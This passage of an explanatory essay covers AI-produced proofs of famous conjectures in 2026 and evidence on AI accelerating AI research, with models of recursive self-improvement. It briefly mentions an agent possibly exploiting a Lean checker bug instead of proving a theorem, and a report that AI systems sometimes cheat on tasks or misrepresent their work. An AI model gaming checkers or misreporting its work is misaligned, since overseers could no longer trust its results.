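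The October results needed surprisingly little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot. Counts of the results differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions 372, while Williams gives 706.

In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, describes reading the AI's proof. She found it full of irrelevant citations and so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also found that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information, which such proofs use as a building block). This is evidence against the idea that the models only recombine published arguments. But Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, that people had so far understood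 almost none of the new proofs.

In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture, now named after them, about polynomials that take yes-or-no variables and give values between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies appreciably, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, no smaller than one over some fixed power of d. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that this rules out a class of quantum speedups that most experts didn't believe in anyway.

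VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix. Both are sums of the same products of entries, but in the determinant half the products carry a minus sign. These signs make it possible to compute the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. The new proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's result as a minimum of about exp(k · (log n)^(4/3)) operations, where k is a constant. This minimum eventually exceeds any power of n, because n^c = exp(c · log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows c · log n, however large c is. OpenAI's bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, is slightly weaker but leads to the same conclusion. The best known method takes around 2ⁿ operations, so the exact number the permanent requires remains unknown.

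The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians had sought the smallest possible ω since Strassen lowered it from 3 to about 2.81. In October OpenAI's model reduced it from about 2.37 to 2.25. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that on November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. About eighteen months earlier, AlphaEvolve had saved a single multiplication in the 4 × 4 case. A search through programs can find a faster method, but showing that nothing faster exists requires a proof, which a general model produced here.

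### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof was a collaboration between Claude and Levent Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge says he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. Near the finish, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". By his timeline, the work took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, and began with one of OpenAI's new results, so it drew on another company's AI-made mathematics. Anthropic had also described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a lesser result about the Riemann zeta function.

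Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Reading them at one line per second, day and night, would take a person more than six months. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Mathematics is so suitable for verifiable rewards because checking an argument can take much less effort than understanding it.

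Checking programs can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had never known an agent to try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. That checker was one of the programs used in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified that the proof is valid and proves the right statement.

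Commentators disagree about how much the result implies for other fields. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right about weddings, because no program can score a wedding plan. They differ over science, where many claims can be tested in principle, but only slowly and at great expense.

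People had also posed all of these problems in advance. Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that inventing a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem. He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026 his answer was "clearly no". The proofs that followed don't settle the question, although Moshkovitz's strange new code suggests that solving a problem can also require invention.

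### Strong at proof, uneven elsewhere

Choosing what to work on is a skill with no automatic checker. Hassabis expects human experts to come up with the conjectures and hypotheses for the next decade or so, using AI as a tool that makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He made that forecast before the proofs of autumn 2026.

Models may already be good at a narrower kind of judgement, predicting which research ideas will work. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes do this better than human experts. This skill is easier to train because an experiment eventually shows whether the idea worked.

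AI has also shown some evidence of good scientific judgement in biology. Hassabis writes that an "AI co-scientist", a group of agents that debate hypotheses, reviewed decades of literature on antimicrobial resistance and arrived at the same hypothesis that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. This is impressive, but people knew the hypothesis was good because the researchers had already tested it.

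Models are also inconsistent. Hassabis told Manyika that a system able to solve very hard Olympiad problems can still get elementary mathematics wrong if the wording of the question changes slightly, which wouldn't happen to a human mathematician. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, a newer general model from OpenAI, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

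Even rare mistakes add up in long work. If a project takes fifty easy steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, the model has about a 36% chance of finishing without an error, assuming the errors are independent. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean catches the bad step and the model can try again. In science, an unnoticed error in interpreting an experiment can spoil everything that comes after it, and finding the error may require another experiment.

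### Mathematics before chess

The popular sequence begins with chess, which general models play badly. Hassabis told Manyika that language models "can't even play chess to an amateur level", let alone learn a new game. He gave no rating, and he spoke before the models of autumn 2026, which may play better. Either way, dedicated programs are far stronger. The best chess program of 2020 was rated 3,558, and the Elo formula gives it odds of more than 100,000 to 1 against an amateur rated 1,500.

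A general model could close the gap by running Stockfish as a tool, as Hassabis expects future models to use AlphaFold when they need a protein's structure. The combination would be superhuman at chess, but the model itself would have learned nothing about the game.

Chess has everything that training with verifiable rewards requires: exact rules, a clear result and unlimited practice. AlphaZero demonstrated how well such training works there. So models' poor chess can't be due to a lack of usable feedback. More likely, developers concentrated on mathematics and code, which are more useful to them, and the skill models gained there did not carry over to chess by itself. If so, a system that proves great theorems won't automatically be good at biology either, and developers will have to find a way to train it in biology, where feedback is slower and noisier.

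Machines mastered chess 29 years before the Riemann proof, but Deep Blue's hand-written chess knowledge contributed nothing to the proof. General models, by contrast, could do research mathematics before they could play chess competently.

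## AI systems doing AI research

AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic and, by the company's own count, lead about a quarter of its research and development. Outside evaluators estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mostly because of help from AI. A separate, very rough calculation suggests that this help alone is not yet enough to keep progress accelerating.

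The training methods behind the proofs of 2026 suit AI research better than they suit biology, because an agent can change a program, run it and measure whether it got faster or more accurate, all on a computer. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to automate this work and unmatched records of how their own staff do it. They think AI may take over AI research before most other jobs.

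### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI systems take over research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. A company can run many copies of a system at once, which adds research capacity as hiring more people would. Chan and colleagues call this capacity the effective workforce. A larger workforce finds improvements sooner and uses them to build a better system, which then helps build its successor.

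The better system can enlarge the workforce in two ways. If it needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If it is more capable, each copy gets more done and can do tasks that previously only people could do. The company can put the new system to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to have the same effect because somebody has to manufacture them and build data centres for them.

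Efficiency gains alone could make an automated workforce grow quickly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in eight months to a little over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The automated workforce would grow more slowly from software improvements alone, since part of the saving came from cheaper hardware.

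Many technologies help improve themselves. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example, so better chips give them better design tools. AI could be different because it may eventually do nearly all the work on its successor, so each improvement would speed up nearly the whole process.

### Twenty million researchers

To estimate the size of an automated workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the amount of text that a company's models can produce in a day by the amount that corresponds to one researcher's working day. They count in tokens, the words and parts of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives

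10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per researcher-day could be about ten times higher or lower, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. Today's leading AI companies employ only thousands.

The calculation assumes that the models have the skill of expert researchers, that they need about as much compute to run as today's models, and that all of the hardware is used for research rather than for OpenAI's customers. Current models can already write 10¹³ tokens a day, but they can't yet do everything an expert can. Even with expert skill, a workforce thousands of times larger would not make progress thousands of times faster, because many of the researchers would duplicate each other's work and all of them would compete for the compute to test their ideas.

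Actual use is much smaller. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Until June, the agents' total running time was below the staff's working time. Running time is a poor measure of how much agents achieve, because an agent may do a day's work in an hour or run all day without making progress.

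### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic concedes the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests some reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines of code as a person would for the same function. People may also be using it to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

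In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to give higher estimates of AI's benefits than field experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions the estimate and argues that a gain of that size would be a reason to expect very capable AI much sooner.

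Even a true fourfold gain in output per person would not make research four times faster, because research also needs compute. The METR note on code includes a guess that the overall pace of progress would double once researchers became about 3.5 times as productive.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September 2026. By this measure, the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

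The 26% figure covers work in which AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. A Claude model rated the work, so it would be useful for people to check a sample. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks that researchers give them. In the six months before the announcement, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

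OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. Researchers gave the agents more of every kind of work during the year, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs in progress. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Models do best when the goal is fixed and the feedback is immediate. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing the same checks. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times faster.

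Agents have also done well on the more open-ended problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

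### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. METR estimates how long each task in a large set would take a skilled person, records which tasks the model completes, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR also reads the curve at 80%. The 80% horizon is always much shorter, and it is more useful for deciding which work to give a model without checking the results.

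In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The horizon therefore grew 180-fold in two years, doubling about every 3.2 months. Anthropic gives the recent doubling time as roughly four months, while Chan and colleagues put it at about three. Both say it used to be about seven months.

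METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable AI systems. It reported that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. An update in January 2026 had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that is still a small enough number that a few extra successes can change the estimate a lot.

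Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend and find that AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. Such forecasts are very sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, 27 months of steady growth gives:

| Doubling time | Time horizon in July 2028 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6 working weeks |
| 4 months | About 10 working months |
| 3 months | About 4 working years |

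These horizons are all measured at 50% reliability. The tasks used are mostly in software engineering and have clear criteria for success, which much research lacks.

### Why the leftover tasks set the pace

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant. The other ten days remain, so the project goes ten times faster and no more, however good the AI is at its part. If AI only does its part ten times faster, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, which is a little over five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

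overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose Claude did the work in Anthropic's 26% figure instantly and gave no help with the rest. By the formula, research would go only about 1.35 times faster, assuming that this work also took up 26% of the time. Any larger gain has to come from help with the work that people still lead.

At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human review has already become a bottleneck, and staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

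The work left to people is increasingly judgement, such as deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill using 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, five months later, reached 64%.

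Because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, those percentages overstate how often the models would choose better than people. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is still informative, since all the models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic also argues that great insights are rare in AI research and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up progress a lot before it has good judgement, though Amdahl's law would still limit the speedup.

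A similar limit applies to the software that AI improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI can improve only one of them, the system can never become more than twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a low ceiling, since a program that already uses its chips at 50% of capacity can at most double its efficiency by using them more fully. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce "growth spurts" that fade when the easy improvements run out, unless AI also starts to make the hard ones.

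### How fast automation could escape the limit

Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on the speedup from automation only if the share of work left to people stays the same. If people do 10% of the work this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 20 times to 40 times. Progress can then keep accelerating even though people always have some tasks left, provided that AI reduces their share quickly enough.

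In a July 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out conditions under which automating research could trigger an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle do so, even though some tasks are hard to automate. The paper's explosion is a mathematical idealisation in which quantities such as research labour become infinite in a finite time.

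The paper's general condition combines several feedback loops. A matrix shows how much faster each resource that grows over time, such as software or chips, would grow if there were 1% more of itself or any of the others. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% better software makes software improve 0.6% faster and chips improve 0.5% faster, while 1% better chips make chips improve 0.6% faster and software improve 0.5% faster. Neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both software and chips are 1% better, each improves 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1% faster. The rate of improvement then grows by a larger percentage than software and chips do, so progress accelerates.

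Income from AI can create further feedback loops. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that abundant machine intelligence could greatly boost other technologies and the production of ordinary goods. Some of the extra income could then pay for more chips and data. These loops are slower than the software loop because factories and data centres take years to build. Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

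### Has AI progress sped up?

Daily life shows little sign of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, the technologist and author Ramez Naam asked the sceptic's question in a title, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" Noahpinion, an economics blog, accepts that machines are overtaking people at almost every mental task and that an intelligence explosion has begun, but observes that "the world remains much the same". Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

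One reply is that AI progress could speed up a great deal well before it changes the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow skills could improve faster and faster while broad ones lag behind. On this view, an explosion is still possible, but sceptics are partly right, because an acceleration confined to coding and mathematics would not cure cancer.

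A better test is whether models themselves are improving faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. A new training method can therefore produce a large speed-up by itself, so not every acceleration is due to AI doing research.

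METR looked for a more recent speed-up inside Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers.

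Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks it likely that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4.

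METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

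Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In August the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

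These findings are good evidence that AI has sped up AI research at least somewhat. They are weaker evidence about AI's abilities in general, because the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up in its own results may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) goes further and disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI takes over AI research.

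Doubling the pace of progress also falls well short of an intelligence explosion, because a year's progress still takes six months. To fit several years of progress into a few months, the pace would have to double repeatedly.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, calculate what it would take for AI systems to keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. Despite Good's argument, fully automating AI research would not guarantee it. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, progress slows even when machines do all the work.

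The condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

The return to research measures how much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. This means effort has had to double each time efficiency doubled to keep up the same pace.

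Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The loop of AI improving AI therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which requires roughly 15% more effort per point.

They then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, as they said in the survey, the gain is about 9% per point, which compounds to roughly fourfold over 16 points. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

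The true figure for this period is probably below 9%, since the survey answers are likely too high and people's work is only part of research effort. But it is an average over more than a year, and later models probably add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues believe the gains from newer systems are approaching the threshold. Two of them write in a METR note on the paper (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

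METR later found that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but this does not show that the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's staff and compute have kept growing, and self-sustaining acceleration has to continue even when that growth stops. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. On that account, the process takes off when each improvement adds enough research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one, regardless of how intelligent the AI is at that point.

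The 15% threshold also depends on the return to research being exactly 1. If the return were 1.4, the threshold would fall to about 11% per point, and at 0.7 it would rise to about 22%.

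## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

AI progress can keep accelerating only if AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort, or r. Fully automated research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Most central estimates of r for AI research are a little above 1, but their margins of error usually extend well below it. Correcting for scarce computing hardware brings several of these estimates below 1.

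### Two early versions of the question

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called the effort to improve a system optimization power and the difficulty of improving it recalcitrance:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose a system does all the work on itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows by a constant percentage each month. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, intelligence grows by a constant amount each month, which is a shrinking percentage. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the percentage itself keeps rising. The formula allows all three outcomes because it doesn't specify how recalcitrance changes.

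Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the same question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI system uses its thinking to improve itself, gains more ability to think, and reinvests that too, like a saver reinvesting interest. The question is whether the rate of return holds up as the system's ability grows. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Natural selection did not become smarter, yet it got from ape minds to human ones within a few million years, so he saw no sign that returns fall off steeply. Neither he nor Bostrom had units for measuring intelligence, so neither could quantify the returns.

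### The growth equation

Researchers now usually start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, which researchers usually measure as compute efficiency. If this year's methods need a third of the compute to match last year's best performance, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is the amount of effective research labour, human or automated.

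The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

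growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth each time A doubles. The formula is Bostrom's ratio again, with E^λ as the effort and A^β as the difficulty.

Once AI systems do all the research, E depends on A. Chan and colleagues consider two kinds of improvement. If better software makes a system cheaper to run, the company can run proportionally more copies, so E doubles when A does. If the improvement makes training more efficient instead, a company gets more capable systems rather than more of them. E then keeps pace with A only if the gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in numbers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". In either case E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

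growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ > β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises, whereas if λ < β, the growth rate falls as A rises. Defining r = λ/β, the first case is r > 1.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages for three fields of AI research, which make r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements have recently needed to double training efficiency. Progress is ten times faster after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Rounded up to nine, they take

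4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Doublings slow down when r is below 1. In the last column of the table, β is still 1.01 but λ is 0.74, so r is 0.73 and each doubling takes about 21% longer than the one before.

| Months needed for | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
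| 3rd doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 7th doubling | 0.9 | 4.5 | 13.8 |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 96 |

Nine doublings make software about 500 times as efficient, and at a steady pace they would take a little over three years. Even with r at 1.39, they would still take about 17 months. The tenth doubling would then take only about 12 days, if a company could train and test a new system that quickly.

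The 17 months also depend on the sizes of λ and β, not just their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and progress takes about 32 months to become ten times faster.

Another uncertain input is the starting pace of progress. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, in effect assuming that full automation brings no immediate gain. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect progress to jump when full automation arrives or soon afterwards, because the automated workforce would be so large. They estimated that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months and guessed that the doubling time might shrink to a month or two.

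If the first doubling takes one month, every figure in the table shrinks by a factor of 4.5. With r at 1.39, all nine doublings take less than four months. With r at 0.73, they take 21 months, and progress has slowed to today's pace by the ninth. An r below 1 therefore rules out a lasting acceleration, but it still allows a burst in which the first four doublings, which would take a year and a half at today's pace, take less than six months.

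### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from research by people. When software improves at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of research publications, as a proxy for research effort. They took software efficiency growth from earlier studies, then calculated which values of r fit both sets of data. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

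Other estimates are lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent figure, which combines estimates of how fast AI systems have become more efficient to run and to train, weighted equally.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
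| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | Above 1, below language models | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Efficiency of running and training AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the lowest central estimate. It also has the best data, because Elo ratings record how strong chess programs were in each year. For the three fields of AI, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate over the whole period, so they couldn't estimate λ and β separately with any confidence.

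Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort, so Ho and Whitfill also used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Compute made up roughly two thirds of the research budget, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 0.96, just under the threshold.

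The numerator, the rate at which AI software improves, is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues, who set the return to research at 1 in their own calculation, list one estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest language models, and two estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, these figures give an r of 0.83, 1.14 and 2.10, so the choice of estimate determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

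### Why efficiency and capability both matter

The growth equation represents software quality as a single number, so enough research labour can make up for any lack of skill. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. On the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

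Tadepalli's alternative separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of compute delivers on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. The company also gains no extra workers if only capability improves, because it spreads the same limited compute over more tasks. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if the returns on both exceed 1.

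To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with data on how long different tasks take people. If the pattern in this data holds for longer tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people, and the returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold. But the sample is small. Only 15 tasks took people longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months.

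The return on efficiency is the closer of the two to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli's central figures are growth of about 2.5-fold a year in efficiency and 2.4-fold in research staff, which give the 1.07 in the table. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depends more on how fast efficiency has been growing than on all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

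### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

All these estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly adding compute. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to software may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones.

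Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is by retraining older network designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of about 2,700, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

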